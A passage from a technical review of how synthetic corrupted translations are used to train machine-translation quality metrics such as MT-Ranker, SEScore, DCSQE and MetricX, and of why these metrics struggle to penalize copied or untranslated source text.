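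This is good evidence that training on damaged sentences makes a metric more robust, but the test covered only a metric trained on bad translations and used on good ones. Copied text poses the opposite problem, because a metric trained on decent translations has to score a terrible one. BLEURT also compares English with English and doesn't use the source, so training on its synthetic pairs could not have shown it how a candidate should differ from the source.

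### How a damaged sentence gets its label

Similarity scores like those used to train BLEURT are easy to compute, but a metric trained on them inherits their faults. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Xu, Tuan and colleagues, 2022) makes this criticism of BLEURT and proposes fixed penalties instead. Its metric, SEScore, is trained on sentences to which a program has added up to five separate errors. After each change, a classifier estimates the probability that the text before the change entails the text after it, and the probability of the reverse. If both probabilities are at least 0.9, the error is minor and the penalty is 1 point. Otherwise the penalty is 5 points.

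In the running example, replacing "carpet" with "sofa" changes the meaning and lowers the score by 5 points. Deleting "black" should also lower it by 5, because "the cat" does not entail "the black cat". Most readers would consider the missing colour less serious than translating "cat" as "dog", but both get the same penalty.

*SESCORE2* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2022), the successor to SEScore, uses a different rule for deletions. It treats a deletion as minor if all the deleted words have a low TF-IDF weight, a measure that is low for words that occur in many texts. The rule correctly treats the loss of "the" as minor, but it would probably also treat the loss of "not" as minor, even though that reverses the meaning of the sentence.

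*HydraQE* (Krahn and Fosler-Lussier, 2026) avoids such cases by using mostly heavy damage. The metric scores translations of speech from the audio recording, on a scale from 0 to 1. An unrelated sentence gets 0, and the reference gets 1. For a shortened translation, or one with many random words in it, the label is half the share of characters that remain unchanged, so a sentence that keeps 60% of its characters gets 0.3. The rule would make no sense for light damage, since a translation that kept 98% of its characters would get 0.49. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier note that changing one or two words can alter the meaning drastically or hardly at all, which makes useful labels hard to calculate.

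MT-Ranker needs only a ranking of the two sentences, and the original is always ranked above the corrupted version. This avoids having to decide how serious an error is, but the ranking can be wrong. For example, the back-translation in the table is as good as the original. Dropping "that" from "She said that the cat was asleep" does no harm, and a language model may fill the gap left by "carpet" with "rug", or with "carpet" again. If many back-translations are as good as their originals, MT-Ranker may learn to recognize the style of machine-made paraphrases instead of errors.

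The reference translation can also be flawed before it is corrupted. Juraska and colleagues label references as perfect in some of their synthetic examples for MetricX-24, although they replaced the Chinese–English references in their own test data because those were known to be of low quality. An automatic change might even improve a poor reference.

Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, provide some evidence on how much people penalize small changes to a translation. They searched for small changes to German–English translations that lowered a metric's score by more than one standard deviation, then had people rate 2,800 of the changed sentences and their originals for meaning. When "a large pot" became "a large casserole", for example, COMET's score fell by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating fell by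 0.95. The metric's drop was significantly larger than the human one in 25 of 36 combinations of metric, test year and type of change.

Huang and Baldwin selected the sentences for a large drop in the metric's score, so the result doesn't show that metrics exaggerate small errors in general. But suitable changes were easy to find. For BLEURT, a program that inserts and replaces words by mask-filling found one for at least 98% of the translations. BLEURT's synthetic training is not necessarily the cause, since such changes were just as easy to find for BERTScore, which had no such training. Huang and Baldwin suggest adding their rated examples to the training data, which would replace guessed penalties with ones based on human ratings.

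### Why the standard methods produce no untranslated text

Word dropping only removes words, so it cannot put a French word into an English sentence. A masked language model fills gaps with words that fit their surroundings, which in an English sentence are nearly always English. BLEURT's model was trained on English, while MT-Ranker's is multilingual and could in theory insert a foreign word. Back-translation also tends to produce English, because its last step is a translation into English.

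Back-translation could still leave a word untranslated by accident. If the second translation model fails to translate "tapis" on the way back from French, the output is "The black cat has been asleep on the tapis". This would be a realistic example of partly untranslated text, but the leftover word matches the source only if the intermediate language is also the source language. No one seems to have counted such cases.

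Newer methods also produce corrupted text in the target language. SMAUG, another program for making errors, changes numbers, names and negation, among other things. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies in multilingual manuals for farm machinery, trains a model on similar planted errors. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) tests metrics by prompting a language model to damage translations to a chosen degree. Even at the most severe level, catastrophic failure, the model is told to write well-formed text in the requested language that is either unrelated to the source or a translation of another sentence. None of the seven categories of synthetic data for MetricX-24 uses source text as the translation either.

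Such data may not teach a metric a general rule that would make it reject copies, for example that a candidate must translate the source, because simpler rules fit the same examples. In each example, the worse candidate is less similar in meaning to the source, less fluent, or both. A copied French sentence has exactly the meaning of the source and is fluent French. In the three-number vectors used earlier, all the damaged English sentences have −1 in the language position, so training on them doesn't show the metric how to score a candidate with 1 there. It may even strengthen the link between similarity to the source and a high score.

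### Corruptions that would produce it

The simplest method replaces the translation with the source sentence. It needs no language model, and the "bad translation" label is more certain than for the standard corruptions, because a copy is almost never an acceptable translation. Leaving out pairs whose reference is nearly identical to the source could avoid the few exceptions.

Partly untranslated text takes more work. A word aligner is a program that links each word of a source to its counterpart in the translation. With its help, the method could run as follows:

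1. Align the source and the translation.
2. Leave out names, numbers and words that are the same in both languages.
3. Choose one or more of the remaining links at random.
4. Replace the linked words of the translation with the source words.

Replacing "carpet" with its aligned source word "tapis" gives "The black cat has been sleeping on the living-room tapis since this morning". Replacing the verb gives "The black cat dort on the living-room carpet since this morning", because "dort" corresponds to "has been sleeping". The label could be the usual 5-point MQM penalty for each such error, or only a ranking of the original translation above the corrupted one. The method would need a further step that changes the spelling or ending to produce adapted words such as "Doubling" in the German example from ACES.

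A language model can do the splicing instead. For *XQ-MEval*, GPT-4o took 102 reference sentences and replaced a phrase in each half of each sentence with its English source. Native speakers then checked the results. Between 171 and 188 of the 204 possible examples per language passed, compared with 194 to 202 for mistranslations. The rule that names may stay in English probably explains some of the extra rejections. The dataset is meant for testing metrics, not training them.

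Both methods risk teaching a metric to penalize every source-language word left in a translation. The training data would therefore also need good translations that correctly keep some of these words, such as "Édith Piaf sings La Vie en rose".

To create wrong-language output, a program could take a collection that has the same sentences in many languages and replace the correct translation with one in another language. For Kazakh, substituting Russian would give far more realistic examples than picking a language at random. Kanojia and colleagues checked the translations that an automatic selection method had picked for WMT26. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, 51 of them in Russian. Of 198 meant to be in Belarusian, 50 were in Ukrainian and 13 in Russian.

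Such examples are useless, however, to a reference-free metric that does not receive the target language, because identical inputs would have a penalty of 0 in some cases and 25 in others. If the two penalties were equally common, a metric trained to minimize squared error would learn to predict 12.5 for these inputs. The developers would first have to add the name of the target language to the input.

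No one seems to have published a metric trained on translations deliberately corrupted by copying the source, splicing in source words or substituting another language, so it is unknown whether these corruptions work as well as their simplicity suggests.

### Whether synthetic errors resemble real ones

In their paper on SEScore2, Xu and colleagues object that modern systems rarely drop random words or write nonsense, so training a metric on obviously broken sentences does little to prepare it for scoring a good system's output. Their method finds sentences similar to the original in a large collection and copies some of the differences into the original, along with making a few random deletions. Averaged over six evaluation tasks, SEScore2's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.279, compared with 0.246 for SEScore. SEScore2 was also trained on far more text, so the more realistic errors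 may not explain all of the improvement.

*Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Geng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports distribution shift in both the synthetic translations and their labels. Distribution shift means that a model's training examples differ systematically from those it is used on. One earlier method, MQMQE, replaces parts of a reference with words to which a translation model assigns low probability, which makes the text less fluent. Another, InstructScore, uses GPT-4 to write the errors, which are fluent but unlike those of a translation system.

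Their remedy, DCSQE, uses two translation models. The first, the generator, translates the source but keeps each reference word to which it assigns a high enough probability. Where it assigns a much higher probability to something else, it outputs that instead. The result stays close to the reference and differs mainly where a real system might make an error. A program then aligns the result with the reference and marks every matching word as correct.

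The second model, the annotator, judges the words that don't match. If it considers a word probable enough, the word counts as correct after all, perhaps as a synonym. The less probable the word, the more severe the error. Because people usually mark whole phrases, a further step widens the marked words to the shortest phrase that contains them. In one example, the source says that a man acted without anyone's consent, and the synthetic translation says "with his consent". The final label covers "take some action with his consent". The sentence score is

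s = 1 − (minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical) / n

where the three terms count the errors of each severity and n is the number of words. One major error in a sentence of 13 words gives 0.62. In a sentence of six words it gives 0.17.

Geng and colleagues trained the same type of reference-free model on each kind of synthetic data, without any human ratings. These are the rank correlations with human scores from WMT 2023, multiplied by 100:

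| Training data | English–German | Chinese–English | Hebrew–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCSQE | 35.78 | 37.54 | 56.46 |
| InstructScore | 12.08 | 30.46 | 31.72 |
| MQMQE | 24.11 | 6.52 | 25.90 |

InstructScore had only 10,000 examples and the others had 500,000, but Geng and colleagues report that DCSQE remained competitive when they cut it to 10,000 as well. After further training on human ratings, the DCSQE model scored 43.17 for English–German, ahead of the 40.47 scored by a CometKiwi model about seven times its size.

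The labels mattered as much as the translations. Without the phrase step, the English–German correlation fell from 35.78 to 30.99, and without the annotator as well it fell to 11.24. The annotator also has to be a different model from the generator, because a model evidently tends to label its own word choices as correct. When a model trained on 5 million sentence pairs annotated its own output, it marked only 1.60% of the words as errors, and the correlation was 25.91. When a model trained on 20 million pairs annotated the same output, it marked 19.23%, and the correlation rose to 35.78.

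Geng and colleagues also compared generators directly. Results were better when the data looked more like real translations, with the share of errors held constant, and when it contained more errors, with the similarity held constant. The strongest generator made almost no errors, so its data left little to learn from, and the medium-strength generator worked best.

If real systems seldom copy source text, synthetic data that match their output will contain few copies, and a metric trained on them will have the same gap as one trained on human ratings. The annotator would probably label a stray French word correctly, since the word should have a low probability in English, but only if the generator produced one. Developers who want a metric to handle a rare failure such as copying therefore have to include it in the training data more often than it occurs in real output.

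The newest work mostly labels real machine translations automatically instead of corrupting text artificially. Doing without human labels is an old idea, and *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (Tuan, El-Kishky and colleagues, 2021) found that models trained on synthetic data performed about as well as models trained on human annotations. *North Small Translate* (2026), on a translation model from Cohere, reports that training on human labels alone was only slightly better than the baseline in preliminary experiments, so the team used a strong language model to mark actual translation errors instead. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) also uses language-model labels to train COMET models, but discards the least severe errors because language models mark too many of them.

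Artificial damage is now used mainly as a supplement. Krahn and Fosler-Lussier start HydraQE's training entirely on damaged sentences, but within 5,000 of its 70,000 steps they reduce these to 0.5% of the examples that lack human ratings. They also don't use damaged sentences to train the part of the model that predicts human ratings, because doing so slightly lowered its accuracy. They suspect that labels calculated by a fixed rule are distributed differently from human judgments.

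Some methods get a wider range of quality by using weaker translations. *Learning from Past Mistakes* collects errors from translation models at different stages of their training. *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) translates texts repeatedly, so that they get steadily worse, and bases the labels on xCOMET scores. The paper warns that any blind spot in xCOMET carries over into the training data. If a text came back untranslated and xCOMET scored it highly, the new metric would learn to score untranslated text highly too.

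*Omnilingual MT* (2026) reduces that danger by using a reference to produce the labels. Several systems translate each source, a reference-based metric scores the translations, and the new metric, BLASER 3, learns to predict those scores without the reference. If one of the systems copied a sentence, the reference-based metric would probably give the copy a low score. But a metric trained this way can learn only from the translations the systems happen to produce, which may be why Cometoid22, trained in much the same way, did poorly on the untranslated pairs in ACES.

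## Training a pairwise ranker on corrupted translations

Moosa and colleagues trained MT-Ranker, a pairwise ranker, on corrupted translations and other automatically labelled pairs, without any human ratings. The model takes a source and two candidate translations and predicts which is better, without scoring either. Its two smaller versions reject over 95% of copied sentences, although none of the artificial errors in their training data leaves text untranslated. All three versions do worse than random guessing on single untranslated words.

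### From three texts to one decision

The input is one text with three labelled parts. In the cat example, "Source" comes before the French sentence, "Translation 0" before "The cat is on the bed", and "Translation 1" before "The cat is on the carpet". The encoder of mT5, the language model on which MetricX is also built, turns every token into a vector that can depend on all three parts. The model averages these vectors into a single vector h (mean pooling) and applies logistic regression:

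p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the number b. As in ReMedy's loss, σ gives a value between 0 and 1. Here that value is p, the probability that Translation 1 is better, and it should be close to 1 in the example. Moosa and colleagues trained three versions: Base with 290 million parameters, Large with 600 million and XXL with 5.5 billion.

The ranker's input doesn't name the target language, but the other candidate often reveals it. If one candidate is a copied French sentence and the other is in English, the copy is in a different language from the other candidate and matches the source word for word. Like other reference-free metrics, the ranker still handles wrong-language output poorly. XXL ranked only 23.5% of the wrong-language pairs in ACES correctly.

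### Three stages of training

The first stage uses XNLI, a multilingual dataset for testing logical inference. It pairs each sentence with others that follow from it, contradict it or do neither. Moosa and colleagues take a sentence in one language as the source and two related sentences in another language as the candidates, and label the one that follows from the source as better. If the source is "Le chat dort sur le tapis", "An animal is asleep" would be labeled better than "The cat is outside". Neither is a translation, but the model learns to reject candidates that contradict the source. A copy always follows from its source, so this stage does not teach the model to penalize copying.

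In the second stage, one candidate is a human reference and the other is a machine translation of the same source, both from the WMT data of 2017 to 2020. The reference always gets the better label, which is sometimes wrong when the translation comes from a strong system. The model also never compares two mediocre translations.

The third stage therefore adds two other kinds of pairs. In one, both candidates are machine translations from the WMT data, and the one with the higher BERTScore against the reference is labeled better. MT-Ranker is given this label but not the reference. In the other kind, a reference translation is paired with a corrupted version of itself. Moosa and colleagues used up to 25,000 translations per language pair to produce about 4 million examples. Each pair appears in both orders, so a candidate's position doesn't indicate whether it is the better one.

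Word dropping and masked-token replacement must have produced most of the corrupted examples, since the team back-translated only 50,000 sentences. Both methods work on tokens, which are often only parts of words. In one of the paper's examples, dropping tokens turned "a particularly ineffective way" into "a particularlyive way". Non-words like "particularlyive" make many of the corrupted candidates easy to recognize without looking at the source.

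Human judgments influenced the training indirectly, because Moosa and colleagues used human rankings from 2017 to 2019 to choose the learning rate, the batch size and when to stop training. The second stage also includes texts from WMT 2020, the year of their main test. The model didn't train on that year's ratings, but it may have trained on the test sentences with the reference marked as the better translation.

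### Agreement with human rankings

The table gives tau-like scores on WMT 2020, multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven language pairs in each direction. OpenKiwi, T5Score and COMET-QE are reference-free metrics trained on human ratings.

| Metric | Reference | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | yes | 18.2 | 42.1 |
| COMET-QE | no | 15.1 | 42.3 |
| OpenKiwi | no | 17.6 | 44.8 |
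| T5Score | no | 16.2 | 48.4 |
| MT-Ranker-Base | no | 20.0 | 45.7 |
| MT-Ranker-Large | no | 21.8 | 51.1 |
| MT-Ranker-XXL | no | 22.0 | 52.2 |

XXL's scores mean that it agreed with human rankings on 61% of the pairs into English and 76% of those out of English. It did better than BERTScore, which had labelled part of XXL's training data using references. On the MQM data of 2020, 2021 and 2022, XXL averaged 22.3, 12.4 and 27.7, compared with 21.0, 12.0 and 25.9 for the best other reference-free metric each year. These leads are small, each equivalent to ranking less than 1 percentage point more of the pairs as people did. Adding human rankings to the training data improved the results on every test set.

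Two other teams have since tested XXL on newer data. *PEAR* (2026), which introduces another pairwise metric, reports that XXL correctly ranked 64.7% of the English–German pairs and 67.8% of the Japanese–Chinese pairs in the 2024 MQM data, excluding ties. *FiRE* reports almost the same figures, 64.5% and 67.3%. The largest CometKiwi model, which was trained on human ratings, reached 66.7% on both language pairs in the *FiRE* test, so MT-Ranker was still competitive with it.

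Moosa and colleagues retrained the Large version without some of the stages and tested it on WMT 2020. Agreement with human judgments fell each time, most of all without the third stage. They take this as evidence that their synthetic data are effective. But removing the third stage removes both the corrupted references and the real translations labelled by BERTScore, so the experiment doesn't show how much the corruptions contributed.

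### Copied sentences and untranslated words

MT-Ranker does very well on errors that resemble the artificial ones in its training data. On ACES, the XXL version correctly ranked 98.5% of the omission pairs and 98.5% of the punctuation pairs. Training on translations with randomly dropped tokens covers both error types directly, since some of the dropped tokens are punctuation marks.

Its results on untranslated text are much more mixed. The table gives the tau-like score for each of the three ACES tests, with the share of pairs ranked correctly in brackets.

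| Version | Copied source | Untranslated word against reference word | Untranslated word against synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.91 (95.5%) | −0.29 (35.5%) | −0.47 (26.5%) |
| Large | 0.93 (96.5%) | −0.16 (42%) | −0.28 (36%) |
| XXL | 0.41 (70.5%) | −0.25 (37.5%) | −0.30 (35%) |

The word-level tests are small and cover only English–German, German–English and French–German. If each has about 150 examples, chance could move a share by about 8 percentage points either way. Most of the differences between versions are therefore uncertain, but nearly all the shares are clearly below 50%, so the ranker usually picked the candidate with the untranslated word over one in which a person had corrected it.

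For XXL, Moosa and colleagues report an overall score of 0.25 on untranslated text, although the average of its three test scores is −0.05. The likely explanation is that they pooled the examples instead of averaging the tests. The category has 1,300 examples, and *ACES* limits each test to 1,000. If there are 1,000 copied sentences and 300 word-level examples, and the word-level examples divide evenly, the pooled score is:

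(1,000 × 0.41 + 300 × −0.275) / 1,300 = 0.25

The score of 0.25 implies between 985 and 1,007 copied sentences, however the other examples are split between the two word-level tests.

Moosa and colleagues list COMETKiwi at 0.23 on untranslated text, just behind XXL. But COMETKiwi's figure is an average over the three tests. XXL averages −0.05, Base 0.05 and Large 0.16, so COMETKiwi is ahead of all three versions.

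The change would lower XXL's total ACES-Score by only 0.3 points, from 18.46 to 18.16, still above the previous leader, KG-BERTScore, at 17.49. But if Moosa and colleagues also pooled the 24,457 mistranslation examples, the total could change more, in either direction, because mistranslation covers many separate tests of different sizes and has five times the weight.

### What could have taught it to reject copies

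BERTScore's labels are one possible source. If a WMT system copied a French sentence, BERTScore would probably label the copy as the worse candidate, and that label would give MT-Ranker information from a reference it never receives. For translations into English, Moosa and colleagues ran BERTScore with a version of DeBERTa, an English language model, which should give French text a low similarity to an English reference.

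The second stage could teach the ranker the same thing in a simpler way, because any copy in the WMT data came from a machine and so was always ranked below the human translation. Both explanations require the WMT data to contain some copies, which are more likely in the output for less supported languages, such as the Khmer and Pashto texts of 2020.

A third possibility is that MT-Ranker needs no examples of copying because it processes both candidates together. In training, both are normally in the same language, and the worse one often contains words that don't belong. The model might treat a French sentence next to an English one as a sentence in which every word is out of place. A metric that scores one candidate at a time has no English sentence for comparison.

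Cometoid22 is only weak evidence against the BERTScore explanation. It also learned from a metric that uses references, and it ranked only 44% to 48% of the untranslated pairs correctly, but the three MT-Ranker versions ranked 48% to 58% correctly when averaged over the tests in the same way. Cometoid22 may also recognize copied sentences but miss untranslated words, and its overall score would not show this.

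The paper's only ablation measures agreement with human rankings, not performance on copies, so it does not test any of these explanations. Testing them directly would require retraining the Large version without the BERTScore labels, then without the second stage, and running the copied-source test each time.

The copied-source test may also be unusually easy for MT-Ranker. *ACES* took some of its copied sentences from XNLI, the collection used in the first training stage, so MT-Ranker may have trained on some of the test sentences, though not on copies of them. The 14 language pairs into English also match XNLI's 14 non-English languages, and MT-Ranker's results could be worse for other languages.

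### Why untranslated words are harder

The standard corruptions may even teach a ranker to favour untranslated words, because they can remove words that a translation shares with the source but never add such words on purpose. For example, if the program drops "Piaf" or replaces "rose" in the good translation "Édith Piaf sings La Vie en rose", it removes a word that also appears in the French source. The better candidate then shares more words with the source than the worse one does. The same happens whenever a corruption changes or removes a name, a number or a title.

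Masked-token replacement may add to the problem. The language model fills each gap with a high-probability word, so the original translation often has the more surprising word. A ranker could learn to favour surprising words, and an untranslated word like "tapis" is very surprising in an English sentence.

Both explanations are conjectures, but they would account for shares below 50%. A lack of training on untranslated words would not explain such shares alone. The link between source words and good translations also fits MT-Ranker's strong performance on the do-not-translate pairs, where the better candidate keeps text from the source. Splicing source words into good translations would provide training examples that contradict this link.

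### Why the largest version does worse on copies

XXL misranks 29.5% of the copied sentences and Large misranks 3.5%, a difference too large to be due to chance with about 1,000 examples. On ordinary translations, XXL agrees slightly better with people, by 0.1 percentage points into English and about 0.5 out of English in the WMT 2020 results. Choosing XXL over Large because of those results would mean accepting an error rate on copies that is 26 points higher.

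Larger models may be more language-neutral, which Moghe and colleagues warn can stop a metric from detecting untranslated output. There is some evidence that MT-Ranker becomes more language-neutral as it grows. On three other ACES tests, the average gap between language pairs from the WMT training data and other pairs was 0.152 for Base, 0.127 for Large and 0.107 for XXL. But Large does at least as well as Base on copies, so performance on them doesn't decline steadily with size.

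XXL also had less training. Its batches contained 32 examples, Large's 64 and Base's 128, and the third stage was limited to 20,000 steps. XXL therefore saw at most 640,000 examples in that stage, Large 1.28 million and Base 2.56 million. If 1 example in 10,000 contained a copy, XXL would have seen at most 64 of them and Base at most 256. This difference could matter a great deal for a rare error but very little for common ones.

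The choice of stopping point may also have mattered. Moosa and colleagues kept the checkpoint that agreed best with human rankings, but two checkpoints could be almost equal on that measure and still treat copies very differently. The paper reports results for only one model of each size, so another training run might give a different result.

### The order of the candidates

Ideally, swapping the two candidates would only swap their probabilities. Training on both orders encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. *FiRE* tested for this consistency on translations into Chinese and found that Base picked the same candidate in both orders for 79.1% of the pairs, Large for 68.5% and XXL for 62.7%.

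*FiRE* also reports that XXL's agreement with people fell from 61.6% to 41.9% when the two candidates were swapped. If the better candidate comes first about half the time, a bias toward one position cannot explain this drop, because the swap should remove about as many errors as it adds. The data may not have been balanced in this way, however. The figures are also in some doubt, because the paper describes the comparison as English–Chinese but elsewhere gives 61.6% as XXL's Russian–Chinese result. The average over both orders would be 51.8%, barely better than guessing and much worse than XXL's results on the 2024 MQM data.

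The order could also have affected the ACES results. Moosa and colleagues don't say whether the good translation came first, second or in random positions. If it was always first and XXL tended to pick the second candidate when uncertain, its scores would be too low. The opposite tendency would make them too high. Running each pair in both orders would remove most of this effect. With p(a, b) as the probability that b is better when a comes first, the combined probability is:

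½ [p(a, b) + 1 − p(b, a)]

This doubles the computation. Moosa and colleagues have released the Base version, so anyone can repeat its copied-source test in both orders, but the order seems to matter most for the XXL version.

### Ranking compared with scoring

The main advantage of ranking is that no one has to decide how serious an artificial error is. Ranking also requires fewer human ratings. Moosa and colleagues cite earlier work in which reproducible DA scores took 15 ratings per translation, whereas one rating each was enough to rank two translations if the ratings were far apart.

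*PEAR* tests whether comparing candidates directly also makes a metric more accurate. It compares pairwise and single-candidate metrics trained on the same human ratings, with the same base models and settings. On the 2024 MQM data, the smaller pairwise metric scored 69.4 when accuracy was averaged over whole systems and segments, and its single-candidate counterpart scored 68.6. The larger pairwise metric scored 69.8, and its counterpart 69.0. Direct comparison therefore raised the average by only 0.8 points at each size.

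MT-Ranker always picks a winner, which is a serious drawback when candidates may be copies of the source. Its output for two copies, or for a copy and nonsense, looks the same as for two good translations. A probability of 0.95 means that one candidate is very likely better than the other, not that it is good. A service that only ranks candidates therefore can't hold back those below a minimum score, as a service that scores them can.

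The ranker can also compare whole systems, but these results are relative too. Moosa and colleagues score each system by averaging the probabilities that its translations beat those of each other system. Suppose system A beats B with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3, and B beats C with probability 0.4. A then scores 0.5, B 0.35 and C 0.65. If all three systems copied every source sentence, each would score about 0.5.

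This method worked well for translation into English, where the Large version's average correlation with human scores was 86.7, compared with 84.8 for T5Score. For translation out of English, the XXL version reached only 88.1, compared with 95.4 for T5Score. The gap came mainly from English–Chinese, where XXL scored 57 and T5Score 96. Pairwise results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This was rare among the 2020 systems, affecting fewer than 1% of groups of three systems for the Large version and occurring in only seven of 14 language pairs.

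### Later pairwise metrics

*PEAR* predicts how far apart two human ratings would be, so it can indicate a near-tie, which MT-Ranker cannot. If Δ(a, b) is the predicted lead of candidate a over candidate b, training adds this penalty for inconsistent answers:

[Δ(a, b) + Δ(b, a)]²

A lead of 2 in one order and −2 in the other adds nothing, while 2 and −1.5 add 0.25. This seems to work, since averaging both orders raised the smaller metric's result only from 69.4 to 69.6. Averaged over three language pairs, that 560-million-parameter metric ranked 68.0% of the untied 2024 pairs correctly, compared with 65.8% for MT-Ranker-XXL. The smaller metric had the advantage of training on human ratings, so its design may not explain its higher accuracy.

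*PEAR* can also compare every system with one fixed translation, called an anchor, which takes 14 comparisons per sentence for 14 systems instead of 91. If the anchor is a good reference, two copied candidates should both lose to it by a wide margin, which would provide the missing warning. But this works only if the metric recognizes copies, and the main results for *PEAR* include no test on copied text. Its training data also contain no artificial examples of known failures. The paper suggests that pairwise metrics are well suited to such examples, because a developer only has to build a good and a bad version of the same translation, but it leaves the experiment to future work.

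*FiRE* uses a prompted language model instead of a trained metric. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, its choices matched human judgments on 65.3% of the English–Chinese pairs and 70.1% of the Russian–Chinese pairs, compared with 60.7% and 61.6% for MT-Ranker-XXL. *FiRE* allows ties, but the model seldom identifies them. When people rated two English–Chinese translations equally fluent, DeepSeek-R1 did so only 6.3% of the time.

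None of *FiRE*'s prompts names the target language, so the earlier concern about copied text applies. The fluency prompt mentions untranslated text only for names of people and places. The candidate that wins more of the three criteria wins overall, so a copy could lose on fluency and still be chosen. A capable model would probably detect that one candidate is not a translation, but *FiRE* doesn't test this.

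## Adding corrupted examples to metrics that give scores

MT-Ranker's developers only had to label each corrupted translation as the worse of two. For a metric that gives scores, developers must instead choose a score for each corrupted translation. They then mix these examples into the human-rated data and train on the chosen scores in the same way as on the human ratings.

MetricX learns by minimizing the mean squared error over N examples:

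L = (1/N) Σ (ŷ − y)²

Here y is the label and ŷ is the metric's prediction. Because the error is squared, a few badly misjudged examples can have a large influence. Suppose the metric gives an empty translation a penalty of 3, and the label is the maximum MQM penalty of 25. The squared error is 22² = 484, as much as 484 rated translations whose predictions are each off by 1 point. Training will quickly correct such an error, and the other scores need not change much because little else in the data resembles an empty translation. Light errors are harder to teach. If the label is 1 and the metric predicts 0, the squared error is only 1, and the damaged sentence looks almost the same as a good one.

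### Empty candidates and perfect matches in MetricX-23

Google's team started adding corrupted examples after MetricX failed a simple test. A reference-based metric should give its best score to a candidate identical to the reference. Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) tested this in *MetricX-23* with the challenge set from *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022). After training on DA ratings alone, the metric scored a copy of the reference above a machine translation only 31% of the time.

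The team made two kinds of synthetic example from WMT data: candidates identical to the reference, labelled with the best possible score, and empty candidates, labelled with the worst. They had about 180,000 examples of each kind but used only a small fraction, equal in number to 1% of the DA data or 2% of the MQM data.

The table shows the effect on the reference test and on agreement with people, which is measured by WMT's tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy. The figures are averages over three training runs of a 3.7-billion-parameter model.

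| Ratings used | Synthetic examples | English–German | Chinese–English | Reference test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | none | 59.77 | 51.45 | 31% |
| DA | yes | 59.56 | 50.61 | 91% |
| MQM | none | 60.77 | 52.72 | 80–90% |
| MQM | yes | 60.96 | 52.93 | 99% |
| DA, then MQM | none | 61.50 | 54.09 | 46% |
| DA, then MQM | first stage only | 61.46 | 53.70 | 82% |
| DA, then MQM | second stage only | 61.61 | 54.05 | 92% |
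| DA, then MQM | both stages | 61.35 | 53.61 | 98% |

Agreement fell most for Chinese–English after training on DA ratings, by 0.84 points. With MQM ratings alone, agreement rose slightly. Several of these differences are no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so the synthetic examples reduced agreement slightly at most.

Later training can partly undo the effect of the synthetic examples. The model trained on them only in the first stage scored 91% on the reference test after that stage, but only 82% after further training on MQM ratings without them. Corrupted examples therefore seem to work best when the last stage includes them, and the models submitted to WMT used them only in that stage.

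Neither kind of example contains source text, and the experiments did not test copies of the source. Google trained the models it later released to the public on a wider range of synthetic data. According to the *MetricX-23* model card, the additions included truncated translations, translations repeated twice, unrelated sentences and gibberish. All of these had the worst possible score, so a translation missing one sentence had the same label as gibberish.

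DEMETR was no longer an adequate test for this range of errors, so Google built a new one by corrupting translations from WMT 2022 in the same ways as in the training data, and used it to choose how much synthetic data to add. Such a test shows whether the metric has learned to recognize those manipulations, but it provides no evidence about other errors.

### The seven categories of MetricX-24

Juraska and colleagues prepared seven categories of synthetic example for MetricX-24. The table illustrates each with invented sentences, using the source "Le chat est sur le tapis." The labels are MQM penalties.

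| Category | Candidate | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | (nothing) | 25 |
| Gibberish | "Of seven carpet Tuesday under." | 25 |
| Fluent but unrelated | "The minister resigned today." | 25 |
| Duplication | "The cat is on the carpet. The cat is on the carpet." | 25 |
| Undertranslation | "The cat is" | 5 to 25 |
| Missing punctuation | "The cat is on the carpet" | 1 |
| Matches the reference | "The cat is on the carpet." | 0 |

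The first stage used one synthetic example for every 100 rated examples, and the second used one for every 5,000.

These few examples were enough to correct the gross errors. MetricX-24 is a hybrid model that can score with or without a reference. In each test pair, only one candidate has the error, and accuracy is the share of pairs where the metric penalizes that candidate more. The figures below are for a version of the model whose second stage used no direct assessment (DA) ratings.

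| Error | With reference: before | With reference: after | Without reference: before | Without reference: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty translation | 51% | 94% | 70% | 94% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 81% | 99% | 82% | 99% |
| Undertranslation | 69% | 96% | 81% | 97% |

Before training on synthetic examples, the reference-based model did no better than chance at telling a translation from an empty line. Afterwards it was nearly always right, and its agreement with MQM ratings had barely changed.

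For missing punctuation, however, accuracy hardly improved with a reference, and it fell from 78% to 69% without one. This may be because the label is so small. Overlooking a missing full stop adds only 1 to the squared error, so at a ratio of 1:5000 these examples have almost no effect compared with the noise in the human ratings.

Juraska and colleagues dropped the duplicated translations from the training data, but training on the other errors still improved accuracy on duplication. Like the other bad examples, a doubled sentence is in the target language, but its length or wording is plainly wrong for the source. A copied source has no such mismatch, so training on other errors seems less likely to help with copying.

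Neither the training data nor the accuracy tests include copied text, so the high accuracy figures for reference-free metrics show only that these metrics can learn to reject other kinds of very bad output.

The last category could even make the model less likely to penalize copied sources. When the input contains a reference and the candidate repeats it, the label is 0, a perfect score. When the input contains only the source and the candidate repeats it, the penalty should normally be close to 25. Both inputs consist of the same text twice, and they differ only in whether the word "source" or "reference" precedes it. Because the synthetic data include only the first case, the model may learn that identical texts deserve a perfect score in general. No one seems to have tested this, but adding copied sources with a label of 25 would provide the missing contrast.

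The duplication category is a useful precedent for such a label. A doubled translation contains the whole meaning of the source in the right language, and a human rater might well mark it as a single major error. Juraska and colleagues still gave it the maximum penalty because a user would consider the output broken. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a sentence the system left untranslated.

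### Language names in MetricX-25

In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) replaced mT5 with Gemma 3, a newer Google language model with 12 billion parameters. They kept a small proportion of the MetricX-24 synthetic data in both stages and added no new categories.

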